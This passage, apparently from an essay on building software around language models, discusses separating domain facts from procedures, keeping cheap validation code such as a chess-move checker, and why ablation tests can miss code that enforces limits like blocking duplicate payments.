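AT&T's rule about the seven slots is a fact about the shelf, so it would be as useful to a language model today as it was to PROSE in 1993. PROSE's method of searching for a valid configuration, however, might well be out of date. A developer who keeps facts separate from procedures can later replace a procedure with a model call, or a model call with code, without collecting the facts again.

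Some code has more than one purpose. The program that rejected illegal chess moves made up for a weakness in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also enforced the rules of the game. A stronger model would propose fewer illegal moves, but there would still be little reason to remove the program because it costs almost nothing to run.

When a team changes to a new model, it can check whether old code is still needed by removing one piece at a time and rerunning the tests. If the results stay the same without the code that splits long papers, that code can probably go. This method is misleading for code that enforces a limit, such as blocking a second payment on the same expense claim. A test set of ordinary claims may include no attempt to pay twice, so the program would pass every test without that code.
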